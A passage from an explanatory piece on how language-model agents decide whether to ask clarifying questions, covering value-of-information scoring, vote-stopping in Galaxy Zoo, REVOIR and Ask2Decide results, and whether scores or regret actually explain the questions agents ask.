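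This method finds the value of combinations of votes because no simulation ends after the first vote. It is also efficient because each simulation provides evidence about every stopping point. Drawing the type at the end helps because the model's beliefs are least reliable when it has few votes. When each vote cost 0.01 cents and a correct answer earned a dollar, the method was as accurate as collecting every vote but used 54% of them. Two standard sampling planners often stopped too early, even with more computing time.

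Applying this to a language-model agent would be harder. In Galaxy Zoo, the only way to gather evidence is to request another vote, and the model predicts votes quickly. REVOIR's five questions and five imagined users require 25 simulated answers, and trying every follow-up question after each answer would require another 625. Sampling whole conversations would avoid that growth, but the imagined users would have to stay consistent over many turns.

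### Whether the score caused the question

Suppose an agent asks when vehicle 1 has to be back. If it uses a rule like REVOIR's, the question's score is part of what caused it to ask, because the agent picks the question with the highest score and asks it only if that score is high enough. A developer can test this by raising the penalty for asking and seeing whether the agent still asks. The developer can also look up which intentions and answers the agent considered.

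Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend building agents in which the language model makes predictions and a separate control layer tracks beliefs and decides whether another question or tool call is worthwhile. The reasons for asking would then be in a part of the system that people can inspect.

An agent can ask a question because of its score even when the score is wrong. The agent that calculated a value of 2 points for an irrelevant medical question would ask it because of that score, although the answer is worthless. The score also does not explain why the language model rated those diseases as likely.

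In Ask2Decide, the agent never sees the regret that the solver calculates. If the agent asks about vehicle 1, it is only a guess that the deadline's regret of 0.353 was the reason. The twins can be used to test this guess. If something like regret had guided the models' questions, they would have asked about relevant facts far more often than about twins, but the difference was only 5 to 12 percentage points, and close to zero on the large tasks. Regret is therefore a poor explanation of the agent's questions, although it does show which facts the agent should have asked about.

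The value of information can better explain why a plan failed than why the agent didn't ask a question. If the agent never learned of the deadline and its route brings vehicle 1 back at 11:00, the missing fact explains the failure, whatever the agent's reasons for not asking. But the solver calculates this value for a perfect planner, and DeepSeek's results on the large tasks suggest that some of its plans would have failed even if it had asked every question that mattered.
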